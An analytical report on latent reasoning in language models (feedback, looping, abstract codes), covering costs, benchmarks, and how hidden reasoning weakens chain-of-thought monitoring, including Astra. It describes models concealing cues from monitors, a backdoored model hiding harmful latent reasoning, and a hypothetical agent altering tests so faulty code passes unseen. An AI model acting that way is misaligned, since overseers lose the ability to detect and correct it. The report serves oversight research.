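*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, that does eliminate written reasoning, but without feeding vectors back into the model. It adds abstract tokens, like those in the previous section, to a finished model. The tokens have names such as A, F or BB.

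The model learns to use the codes in two alternating training stages. In one, it receives a question, a written solution, a string of codes and the answer, but a mask prevents the answer from drawing on the written solution directly, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the codes. In the other, the written solution is absent, and the model learns to produce codes from the question alone. Reinforcement learning then favours strings of codes that lead to answers another language model scores highly. In the researchers' illustration, a problem about a car journey takes eight written steps or 13 codes.

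Ramji and colleagues report using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than written reasoning, with comparable performance on mathematics, following instructions and questions that combine several facts. This reduction doesn't count the tokens in the answer. For example, if a model uses 1,160 reasoning tokens and a 200-token answer, cutting the reasoning by a factor of 11.6, to 100 tokens, reduces the total from 1,360 to 300, a factor of about 4.5.

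This result bears on the capacity argument because a code carries less information than a word. There are only 702 one-letter and two-letter codes, so each carries under 10 bits. The rest of the information must pass through the key-value cache, in the vectors that the model stores at each code's position. According to the paper, those vectors are the only route from the written solution to the answer during the masked stage of training. A developer that wanted shorter reasoning could therefore get much of the reduction from post-training, without a new architecture or a wide feedback channel.

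### Adding a vector to each word

The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 keeps its text and feeds the previous step's top-layer vector h back through a gate:

next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here e is the token's vector, W_H and W_G are learned weight matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore determines what fraction of each entry is kept. The extra arithmetic is less than 1% of a forward pass, so c hardly changes.

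Wang and colleagues trained versions with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. A model trained with only one round of feedback accumulated error and became unstable when the loop ran for longer. When the researchers gave 3% of the training batches a second round, the model's prediction error stayed flat through 30 rounds. This suggests that training can prevent error from accumulating, at least in models of this size.

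The scores below are for models that were also trained to follow instructions. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems, and HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, 400 billion tokens | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens, feedback off | 68.1 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 |
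| Same weights, feedback on | 70.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 41.4 |
| Same weights, feedback on, prompt processed twice | 73.1 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 42.3 |
| Standard transformer, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |

Switching the feedback on raises every score, by between 0.7 and 3.6 points. The weights are the same in both cases, so the gain must come from the feedback. The comparison with the standard model is less favourable, because the full-bandwidth model in the table used as much training computation as a standard model would on 600 billion tokens. A rough interpolation between the two standard models suggests that one trained on 600 billion tokens would score about 69.2, 46.8, 47.1 and 41.0. The full-bandwidth model with feedback scores around two points higher than that in mathematics, about the same on MBPP and slightly lower on HumanEval, unless it also processes the prompt twice.

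These are useful gains of the kind developers pay for, but they are small compared with the capacity that Wang and colleagues added. Each of their vectors has 1,536 entries, or 24,576 bits, while each token carries 16.6 bits, so a vector can hold almost 1,500 times as much information as a token.

Another of their measurements suggests that the model makes little use of long hidden chains, in which information passes from vector to vector over dozens of steps. To restore an old conversation exactly, the program would have to replay it one token at a time, because each step depends on the vector from the step before. The researchers approximated this with a few passes over the whole text at once. Three passes can trace the feedback back only a few tokens, yet on four answers averaging 420 tokens, the approximation's most likely next token matched the original model's 99.88% of the time. A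 model trained with more rounds of feedback, or with reinforcement learning while the feedback is on, might learn to use longer chains.

The effect on T is also unsettled. Before instruction training, the model often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on, as one would expect if it kept some intermediate results in the vector. The effect was weaker after instruction training, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the model was imitating worked examples from ordinary models, which write out all their intermediate results.

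Developers might not have to train a new model from scratch to use this method. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) describes a recipe for adding similar feedback to a pretrained model.

### Running the layers again

Looped transformers do more computation at each token but don't pass more information between tokens. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) distinguishes recurrence within a token from recurrence between tokens, and notes that stored information still moves up through the layers of a looped model from one token to the next. A result from the second pass at one token is available only to later layers of the second pass at the next token.

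Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on 800 billion tokens. It has three parts: a prelude P of two layers, a core R of four layers and a coda C of two. For an input x,

e = P(x)
s₀ = random numbers
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r
output = C(s_r)

The core receives the processed input e on every round along with its own previous result, which keeps the repetition stable. With r = 32 rounds, the eight layers perform 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. The researchers varied r at random during training so that users could choose it later. More rounds improved the scores by amounts that depended on the task. In a review of looped transformers, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reports that scores on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight rounds,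 while scores in mathematics and programming kept improving.

Geiping and colleagues say that their model's performance improves up to a computational load equivalent to 50 billion parameters. This figure describes how much computation the model uses, but is easy to misread as a claim that it performs like a model of that size. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters, so running it 32 times, plus the other layers, takes roughly as much arithmetic per token as a 50-billion-parameter model.

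*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. They run their whole stack of layers up to four times. After each round, a small gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there, and the model stops when the accumulated probability passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.3 after the first round and 0.5 after the second, the accumulated probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and a model with a threshold of 0.6 stops after two rounds. Without a correction in training, the gate drifts towards always using all four rounds, so the researchers added a term that rewards it for spreading probability across the possible stopping points.

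Zhu and colleagues report that the two models match standard transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks, using two to three times fewer parameters. They don't use less arithmetic, because running 2.6 billion parameters four times is equivalent to running about 10.4 billion once, more than the 8-billion-parameter model uses in its single pass. Ouro's reasoning versions also still write out a chain of thought, so their scores reflect both looping and written reasoning.

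The same researchers found that looping doesn't help a model store facts. Their test models held about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with or without loops. Looping did improve the models' ability to combine facts they already had. Frontier models are expected to know a great deal about many subjects, so developers can't simply replace parameters with loops.

### When looping pays for itself

A model that runs all its layers r times per token uses r times as much computation per token as it would in a single pass. Looping therefore saves computation only if the model processes fewer than 1/r as many tokens. At r = 2, a job that took 1,000 tokens without looping has to take fewer than 500.

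To break even, the looped model has to cut its reasoning by more than half, because it also has to process the question and write the answer, and looping shortens neither. Suppose the question is 500 tokens, the reasoning 2,000 and the answer 300, for a total of 2,800. The looped model has to stay under 1,400. The question and answer take up 800 of those, which leaves fewer than 600 for reasoning, a reduction by a factor of at least 3.3. If a long document brought the question to 3,000 tokens, the looped model couldn't break even with no reasoning at all. Looping only half the layers makes it easier to break even by lowering the multiplier from 2 to 1.5, and reusing a stored prompt across many requests also helps.

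Feeding vectors back into the model saves computation with a much smaller reduction in text than looping requires. The full-bandwidth transformer adds less than 1% to the computation per step, so it breaks even when it shortens the text by about 1%, provided that it processes the prompt only once. On running costs alone, a developer would have more reason to try feedback than looping. Feedback also hides more of the model's reasoning.

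Written reasoning, the baseline for measuring latent reasoning's gains, is also getting shorter. Raschka notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance. A more capable model needs fewer tokens because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, even if it reasons in the same way. Forecasters should account for this before attributing a new model's lower token use to latent reasoning.

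A developer that decides to loop may have no interest in shorter text, though. It may be choosing between a looped model and a deeper one with the same cost per token, and then the factor of r cancels out. The question becomes which of the two gives better answers. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares very small models by their prediction error, where lower is better:

| Model | Prediction error | Tokens per second in training |
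|---|---|---|
| Three blocks, run once | 3.112 | 131,500 |
| The same design, run twice | 3.055 | 86,100 |
| Six different blocks, run once | 2.951 | 88,900 |

A block here is one layer. Looping achieved about a third of the improvement that extra layers did, at about the same speed. Running the looped model three times, instead of the two it was trained for, raised its error to 3.288, which is worse than not looping. At 1 billion parameters, *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) finds that two and four rounds both reduce the error, but again require more training computation.

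Looping does better in larger experiments. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that ran the middle half of the layers twice and narrowed the model to keep computation per token, parameter count and cache size about equal to an ordinary model's. With models of up to 54 billion parameters, its fitted curves imply that looping needs 6.8 to 18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error. In an earlier study that he reviews, ordinary transformers were ahead at the smallest size, but a looped design caught up as the models grew. On an expensive training run, a saving of that order would justify two passes per token, which add little hidden depth, but it is not evidence for using hundreds of latent steps.

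### Memory, traffic and waiting time

Computation is only one of the things a developer pays for, and the published savings often concern another.

Looping saves memory for weights but not for the cache. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, has 22 blocks and runs them twice, so it stores about half the block weights of a 44-block model. The second pass produces different results from the first and needs its own cache entries, so the cache is as large as that of the 44-block model. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports an attempt to share one cache between the passes. According to Raschka, this halved the cache but made the model worse, and the released version keeps separate caches. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the doubled peak in attention memory prevented the model from doing long tasks on a computer with 32 GiB of memory until he changed the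 program to process the prompt in pieces.

Saving weight memory matters most on a phone or laptop, which holds the weights for a single user. In a data centre, thousands of conversations can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. A frontier developer therefore gets less from this saving than a company that makes small local models. Coconut and Abstract Chain-of-Thought do shrink the cache, because they shorten the text, but a count of arithmetic operations doesn't include this advantage.

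To produce a token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and when few people are using the model this memory traffic can take longer than the arithmetic. A large looped stack saves storage but not memory traffic, because it doesn't fit in the chip's fastest memory and the chip normally has to fetch the same weights again on every pass. Geiping and colleagues point out that during training, however, a model with fewer weights and more arithmetic per weight needs less communication between chips, which helps when the connections between them are slow.

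Waiting time depends on how many layers have to run one after another. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens runs 100,000 layers in sequence. If it looped through its layers twice per token and wrote 600 tokens, it would run 120,000, and the user would wait longer for a shorter text. Some systems save time by predicting several tokens in one pass. Wang and colleagues say that their feedback design can't yet do this, because each token needs the vector from the one before. A developer that already relies on this technique would lose that speedup in exchange for a few points of accuracy.

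### What models already do without writing

The comparison so far assumes that a model without latent reasoning has to write out its working, which is becoming less true for short tasks. *Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, estimated the 50% time horizons of 14 models with no chain of thought. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. It was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

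If the trend held for three years, 3 minutes would become about 23 minutes. The slow end of the interval gives 9 minutes and the fast end almost five hours. With 14 models and an interval this wide, the trend can't predict any particular year well, but even the slow end of the interval implies growth.

A doubling every 373 days is growth of about 97% a year, while Redwood Research expects the serial depth of ordinary transformers to grow by only about 22% a year. Minutes of human work and layers of computation are different units, so the two rates needn't match, but the gap suggests that added layers explain only a small part of the trend. Models presumably also recognize more problems from training, do more of the work in parallel and use each layer better, none of which requires looping or feedback.

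The trend weakens text monitoring, which depends on the model having to write out its reasoning. Suppose a coding agent could cheat by altering a test so that faulty code passes, and a programmer would need two minutes to work out how. An agent with a one-minute horizon would usually have to plan this in its chain of thought, where a monitor could catch it. An agent with a three-minute horizon might do it with no written plan, even on an architecture that every question in the previous section would classify as ordinary. Horizons vary between kinds of task, so the figure for GPT-5.5 can't be applied directly to cheating. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also said that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting worse for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture (quoted by Raschka).

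This trend could make adoption either more or less likely. A model that can do 20-minute tasks without writing has less to gain from latent steps on everyday requests, so the remaining gains would be in long, difficult work. But the developer would also have less to lose by switching, since its monitors would already be missing more of the model's reasoning. Forecasters who want to predict whether overseers will still be able to read models' plans should forecast the no-writing horizon separately, because monitoring could fail even if a question about latent reasoning resolves no.

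## Estimating what latent reasoning costs in training and oversight

Latent reasoning looks cheapest when training costs are excluded. Passing vectors from one token to the next slows training, and there is no existing dataset of latent thoughts for a model to learn from. After release, the developer also loses reasoning text that its engineers and safety staff use.

### Why feedback slows pre-training

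Ordinary pre-training is fast because the hardware can process every position in a text at once. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so one pass through the layers trains the model on thousands of next-token predictions. A 100-layer model computes 100 layers in sequence, whether the text has 10 tokens or 8,192.

If processing each token requires the previous token's top-layer vector, a 100-layer model must run 8,192 × 100 = 819,200 layers one after another to process 8,192 tokens. The amount of arithmetic hardly changes, but most of the chips sit idle.

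The trouble comes from feedback that is nonlinear, as *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out. Hardware can merge two linear updates of the form sₜ = aₜsₜ₋₁ + bₜ into one:

sₜ = aₜaₜ₋₁sₜ₋₂ + (aₜbₜ₋₁ + bₜ)

Merging two neighbouring steps gives a step of the same form, so repeated merging in pairs covers 8,192 tokens in 13 rounds. Linear attention, the mechanism in Kimi K3, can use this shortcut. A full stack of transformer layers is nonlinear, so two passes through it don't reduce to a single pass.

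A developer could keep the chips busy by training on thousands of texts side by side, but the length of a training run limits how much this helps. If a batch of texts takes a 100-layer model at least 15 milliseconds, however many chips share the work, exact feedback over 8,192 tokens raises that minimum to 123 seconds. Training runs rarely last longer than six months, because developers want to use the latest chips and algorithms, and six months is enough for about 128,000 such batches. At 2,000 texts per batch, the model would train on 2.1 trillion tokens, compared with 7.7 trillion for the small Ouro models. Larger batches would help only up to the "critical batch size", beyond which adding texts to a batch teaches the model little more.

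Looping a fixed number of times within each token almost entirely avoids this problem. The hardware can run the first round for every position at once, then the second, as if the model had more layers. This no longer works if the model saves memory by letting early rounds read what the last round stored at previous tokens. That feedback between tokens means exact training has to go one token at a time again, and the hidden reasoning can grow with the length of the text.

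Loops still take time. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes a "latency wall" that limits how many batches fit into a training run, because deeper models take longer to process each batch. *13 Arguments* presents this as a reason not to build large recurrent models. In the example, two loops raise the minimum time per batch to 30 milliseconds, which would still leave room for more than 500 million batches, so a few loops stay far below the limit. The wall also applies to any other added depth, including extra layers in an ordinary model. A deeper pass could save time overall if the model learned more from each text, though *13 Arguments* doesn't assume this.

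### Ways around the slowdown

Training runs a model forward, then traces errors back through it by backpropagation. Geiping and colleagues shortened the backward stage in their looped model by tracing errors through only the last few rounds, a method called truncated backpropagation. If a model runs 32 rounds and the algorithm traces back through 8, it skips three-quarters of the backward work in the loop and doesn't have to store results from the skipped rounds. This only partly solves the parallelism problem, because the forward stage still has to run in order. Training also can't directly reward useful computation in the early rounds.

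Approximate feedback deals with the forward stage. Training the full-bandwidth transformer with one or two rounds of feedback over a whole text at once took about 1.5 times the usual computation. *13 Arguments* said in 2025 that training on short chains had not yet worked at scale. It has now worked in a model with 1 billion parameters, still far smaller than a frontier model. But each round extends the chain by only one token, so the model did no long hidden reasoning during pre-training. The model's architecture does allow long chains, which is why Sheffield and colleagues regard scaled-up versions as especially concerning.

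A developer can also pre-train an ordinary transformer and convert it afterwards, as Hao and colleagues did with Coconut. *13 Arguments* suggests that retraining could cost more than the converted model would save in use. That is plausible for a research model, but a frontier developer can spread the cost over many more users. If a company spent $5 billion a year on running its models, a $100 million conversion would pay for itself in a year if it cut that spending by 2%. But Coconut's problem was that it made the model worse at math.

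Feedback should slow reinforcement learning less than pre-training, because in reinforcement learning the model already writes its attempts one token at a time. Developers once used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for everything after it, according to *13 Arguments*, while xAI's announcement of Grok 4 implied that the two had become equal. Suppose feedback made pre-training ten times slower and had no effect on reinforcement learning. With the old split, 101 units of training time would become 1,001, or 9.9 times as long. With an equal split, 200 units would become 1,100, or 5.5 times as long. So the growth of reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make recurrent pre-training practical. It matters much more in combination with conversion, because a developer could leave pre-training unchanged and still do half of its training with feedback.

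Feedback also complicates reinforcement learning. After an attempt, an ordinary transformer can process all the text in parallel to work out how the weights should change. A model with feedback has to replay the attempt in order, unless the program saves the vectors and treats them as fixed inputs. In that case, the program can't trace errors back through the chain.

### Learning from long chains

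Tracing errors through a long chain is difficult even when time is plentiful. If a model's internal state passes through n steps, the effect of the first state s₀ on the final error E is a product:

∂E/∂s₀ = ∂E/∂sₙ × Jₙ × … × J₁

Each J measures how strongly a step's output responds to its input. Each J is a matrix, but the problem is easier to see with single numbers. If every factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps, so the model learns almost nothing about its early steps. If every factor is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold, and a small error can badly damage the weights.

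Reinforcement learning on written reasoning avoids this long product, because it never has to trace a change through more than one stack of layers.

Researchers have known about unstable gradients since at least 1994, and *13 Arguments* infers that someone would have found an easy solution by now if one existed. It also expects a successful latent model to need an architecture very different from today's, because small modifications of the transformer had failed. The full-bandwidth transformer weakens the second point because it is a small modification that improved math scores. It also stayed stable through 30 rounds of feedback, but that doesn't show that a model can learn to plan over 1,000 latent steps, where the gradient problem is worst.

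Written reasoning also has an advantage in training data. The internet contains proofs, worked solutions and arguments in which people wrote down their intermediate steps, and developers add more such text generated by their own models. Pre-training on this text teaches a model to reason in words before reinforcement learning begins, but no equivalent collection of vectors exists for teaching latent reasoning.

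Researchers can use written solutions to teach latent reasoning instead. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) describes two methods. In CODI, one model learns to solve the same problems both with written steps and with a few vectors, and training makes its internal state just before the answer more similar in the two cases. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that must reconstruct each written step from the matching vector. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way gained most but not all of the benefit of written reasoning on school math.

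Both methods teach a model to compress solutions that people could have written, so any better way of thinking would have to come from later training. *13 Arguments* also notes that a useful model must eventually produce essays, emails and code. The model gains less from latent reasoning if its latent concepts are close to words, and translating them takes effort if they are far from words.

The shortage of examples matters most for designs that replace text, because a model that keeps its text and passes a vector alongside it can still learn from ordinary documents.

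### What readable reasoning is worth to a developer

If a model ignores an instruction, an engineer can read its chain of thought to find out whether it misunderstood the instruction, forgot it or prioritized something else. With a latent reasoning model, the engineer would have to change the prompt and try again, or study the model's internal activations.

Developers also use reasoning text as training data. *13 Arguments* points out that OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" method trains models on reasoning text distilled from other models. Developers can train a model on text from another model with a different size and architecture, whereas a vector has meaning only for the weights that produced it. A commenter on the same post suggests that a model could also review a failed solution, insert a remark where it went wrong and continue from there. If the edited version led to a better answer,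 the developer could train on it. The post's author replies that latent models might also learn to reflect on their own reasoning, but that this could be much harder.

*13 Arguments* cites Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which detect misuse by monitoring what a model produces. Latent reasoning would weaken misuse detection less than this example suggests, because classifiers could still screen the model's answers and actions. They would miss cases where the output looks harmless and only the reasoning reveals its purpose. OpenAI also finds that longer chains of thought tend to be easier to monitor, so latent reasoning that only shortened the chain of thought could still make monitoring harder.

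Customers would probably miss little of this value, since developers often show them only a summary of the reasoning. A latent model could write a plausible explanation after the fact, and many users would not notice the difference. Customer demand is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from switching. Most of the loss would fall on the company's own engineers and safety staff, who may have some say in the choice of architecture. They would have to argue that readable reasoning was worth more than the capability gained by switching, and *13 Arguments* expresses doubt that companies would keep it for long if latent models were much more capable. Their case may also be weaker than before, since *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites recent evidence that written thoughts are becoming a poorer guide to how frontier models reason.

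### Monitoring looped models

Running layers again doesn't remove the written reasoning, although Raschka notes that a model might write fewer reasoning tokens with more passes. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* agrees that total depth matters much more than how a model reaches it. Its author guesses that a model that runs 32 layers twice is slightly easier to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once, because reusing weights limits what the second pass can compute.

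Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether loops make a difference. They gave models problems with a cue, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and asked another model to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue and relied on it. Some correct answers would have happened without the cue, so the score allows for this. If p₁ is the success rate with the cue, p₀ the rate without it and f the share of successes that the monitor flags, then

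score = min(f ÷ ((p₁ − p₀)/p₁), 1)

For example, if a model succeeds 80% of the time with a cue and 40% without, the cue must account for at least half of the successes with the cue. A monitor that flags 30% of those successes scores 0.6 (0.3 / 0.5).

In the first experiment, the researchers ran the Ouro models with four, six and eight rounds per token on eight tasks. When the prompt told the 1.4-billion-parameter model to conceal the cue, going from four rounds to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Neither accuracy nor output length explains the drop, since average accuracy hardly changed and the model didn't write less. However, Ouro's training used at most four rounds, so some of the effect could come from running the model beyond that range.

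The second experiment compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model that makes two passes per token, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. With the same instruction to conceal the cue, the looped model averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. The models differ in training data and ability as well as architecture, so this comparison could miss a moderate effect of looping, but it makes a large effect from two passes less likely.

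Nick Kuhn and two co-authors reported in September 2026 that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in the setting they studied. This fits the other results if monitorability depends on the number of passes. Two passes might reduce it only a little and eight or more might reduce it a good deal, but nobody has shown how many passes would cause a large drop in a frontier model.

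### Replacing text with interpretability

When a model reasons without text, an overseer can still examine its internal activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from those activations.

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a version of GPT-2 to reason about social situations in vectors. A marker in the prompt made the model reason towards a harmful action, but it usually acted on that reasoning only when a second marker was also present. With only the first marker, 91.7% of its answers were harmless, almost the same as with no marker. A probe could tell prompts with only the first marker from prompts with no marker 89.4% of the time using the first latent vector, but only 58.3% of the time using the sixth (chance is 50%). Ramjee suggests that monitors should concentrate on the early part of latent reasoning.

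The result shows that harmless answers can follow harmful latent reasoning, at least in a small model trained to behave that way. The evidence for detection is weaker because, in both training and testing, the two groups differed in whether the prompt contained the first marker. The probe might therefore have recognized traces of the marker rather than the harmful reasoning. Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing* shows how easily this can happen. Probes in a tiny looped model scored perfectly at every depth on a task where some inputs leaked information about the reward, but so did probes that saw only the input and probes on the model before reinforcement learning.

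Ferreira and colleagues avoided that confusion by including a hint in every prompt. Their monitors had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case where the hint changed the answer than to a random case where it didn't. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In math, written reasoning helped show when the model had relied on a hint, because the reasoning often contradicted the answer. The last calculation did not match the answer in 79% of cases where the model had relied on the hint and 4% of the rest. A language model that read the text, without being trained to detect hint use, scored 0.87 on a second set of math problems. A trained probe on the CODI model also scored 0.87. Turning CODI's vectors into their nearest words helped too, since the words often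 corresponded to numbers in the calculation.

The results differed for everyday questions. People can justify many answers to them, so the written reasoning contradicted the answer less often and gave text monitors less evidence. Probes did better on familiar questions but generalized poorly to a second set, where the SIM-CoT probe's score fell to 0.53. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether reasoning is written or latent.

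That conclusion applies to one model with 1 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained to rely on hints. The hints were always correct, so the model relied on them only when it would otherwise have got the problem wrong, and the probe may have partly detected how hard the problem was. The probe also needed labelled examples of the behaviour, which an overseer may not have for a new kind of deception. Someone reading a model's written reasoning can notice a suspicious plan without knowing in advance what to look for.

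The best evidence so far from a larger model comes from DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that revises each block of text up to 48 times and passes both tokens and vectors between revisions. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read the vectors, but only 1.1 times if they can. In normal use DiffusionGemma makes 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the larger figure to about a third.

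Each vector is mostly a blend of word vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word. Limiting the blend to words with a probability above 3% caused no loss on tests of coding, math and science. More than 85% of those words were guesses at the final text near that position, or close in meaning to it. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought. This may be partly because long answers take many blocks, and the model reads finished blocks as ordinary text.

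Some of the model's reasoning still disappeared from the final text. In one number puzzle, it had to replace certain digits with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the digit first, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor would have needed the intermediate drafts to see this.

Interpretability worked here partly because the architecture keeps the vectors close to words. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a large amount of reinforcement learning, could make future models much more opaque. If a developer can replace the vectors with a few likely words and lose nothing, the vectors held little that words couldn't express. Vectors that gave a model a large advantage over text would be more commercially attractive, but they would probably be harder to translate into words.

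The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, interviewed 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-profit groups and universities for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026). The paper describes the chain of thought as the most informative signal available to monitors today and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Developers have begun to use simple probes in products, but Taylor and colleagues judge that methods based on a model's internals are not yet mature enough to compensate for losses elsewhere. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant. UK AISI also says that existing oversight techniques largely work well on current systems, so a developer that switched to latent reasoning now would lose useful oversight before a replacement was ready.

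### Which costs will fall

Research can lower most of the training costs, and a published solution lowers them for every developer. Approximate feedback has already made pre-training much less sequential, and better conversion methods would let companies reuse the pre-training they have already done. Methods for teaching latent reasoning from written solutions should also improve with practice. Exact training on long chains will remain slow because each step needs the result of the one before, but a company that uses only short chains may never need to do it.

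The extra work of oversight will probably outlast the technical obstacles to training, because it recurs with every new model. Overseers who rely on probes have to retrain them for each set of weights and check that they work on unfamiliar behaviour, whereas a monitor that reads English needs little change for the next model. Better interpretability would reduce this work, but it could also make latent reasoning easier to justify. Technical obstacles therefore deserve more weight in a forecast for 2027 than in one for 2032, when adoption may depend mostly on whether developers still want reasoning they can read.

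## What is known about recurrence in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the main test case so far for forecasts about latent reasoning. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, two days after a news report said that it used a form of recurrence. OpenAI has published a lot about how hard Astra is to monitor but very little about its architecture, so people who agree on all the public facts can still disagree about whether developers have begun to adopt latent reasoning.

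### The report and OpenAI's replies

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer. According to Hashim, the claim came from a single anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". The source said the technique improved the model's performance but would lead Astra and models like it to reveal less of their thinking. The Information added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, and that the design resembled the looped model built by Geiping and colleagues. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a long commentary on the release, quotes parts of the article.

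The Information also reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* repeats this claim from The Information, and Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* takes it from TechCrunch, which took it from The Information. All of this coverage is therefore one piece of evidence. It is weak evidence about what either developer will release, because companies discuss many techniques they never use.

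About four hours after the story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and said that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, were "within a factor of two of GPT-4" in depth. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

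Pachocki didn't deny that Astra loops, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping. That would confirm the looping, but Pachocki's post doesn't mention it. Another OpenAI researcher, Joshua Achiam, wrote that he would neither confirm nor deny any of the reporting.

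OpenAI released two documents with the model on 3 September, the *Safety overview* (2026) and the much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both acknowledge that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card's section on training covers data and reinforcement learning but not architecture.

Kahn also wrote that Pachocki would share more details of the architecture, but Pachocki had promised only to explain why monitoring was getting harder. He did so on 6 September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), where he gives three reasons and does not mention loops or depth.

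| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Stated by Pachocki, without figures for either model |
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | Confirmed by OpenAI, with test results |
| Astra is a looped transformer | Reported from one anonymous source; not officially confirmed or denied |
| OpenAI limits the looping to keep reasoning legible | Reported |
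| Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed looping | Reported |
| Astra makes three or four passes per token | Inferred by an outside researcher from Pachocki's post |
| Looping made Astra harder to monitor | Suspected by some outsiders; OpenAI researchers blame other causes |

Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, because the technique has worked in published studies and the report fits Pachocki's statement. He also points out that the statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

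### What "within a factor of two" allows

OpenAI has never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has, but Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 for illustration. On that assumption, Astra could run 60 to 240 layers before it emits a token. It could reach 240 with 240 separate layers, two passes through 120, or four passes through 60. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four passes, on the grounds that a looped model's stack is probably somewhat shallower than GPT-4's but at least half as deep.

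The number of passes could be much higher if only part of the stack repeats, and Kahn says that OpenAI used the method for a portion of the model. If a 60-layer model repeated only four of its layers, it could run those four 46 times and still stay at 240 layer executions (56 + 4 × 46). A later leak that Astra "loops 40 times" would therefore not show that Pachocki had misled anyone.

Long latent chains would exceed the bound if Pachocki's "computation graph" covers everything between one readable token and the next. A 60-layer model that fed its top-layer vector back without producing a readable token in between would reach 300 layers on its fifth pass. But Pachocki didn't define the term, and if his figure describes a single forward pass, it leaves out any vectors the model carries from one token to another.

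Statements by his colleagues make that gap less worrying. Micah Carroll denied that OpenAI was using neuralese models. Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a frontier lab trained a frontier-scale recurrent model would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and that "this day is not today". Read literally, Korbak's post contradicts The Information, since a looped transformer is recurrent, but he probably meant models with long chains of hidden reasoning.

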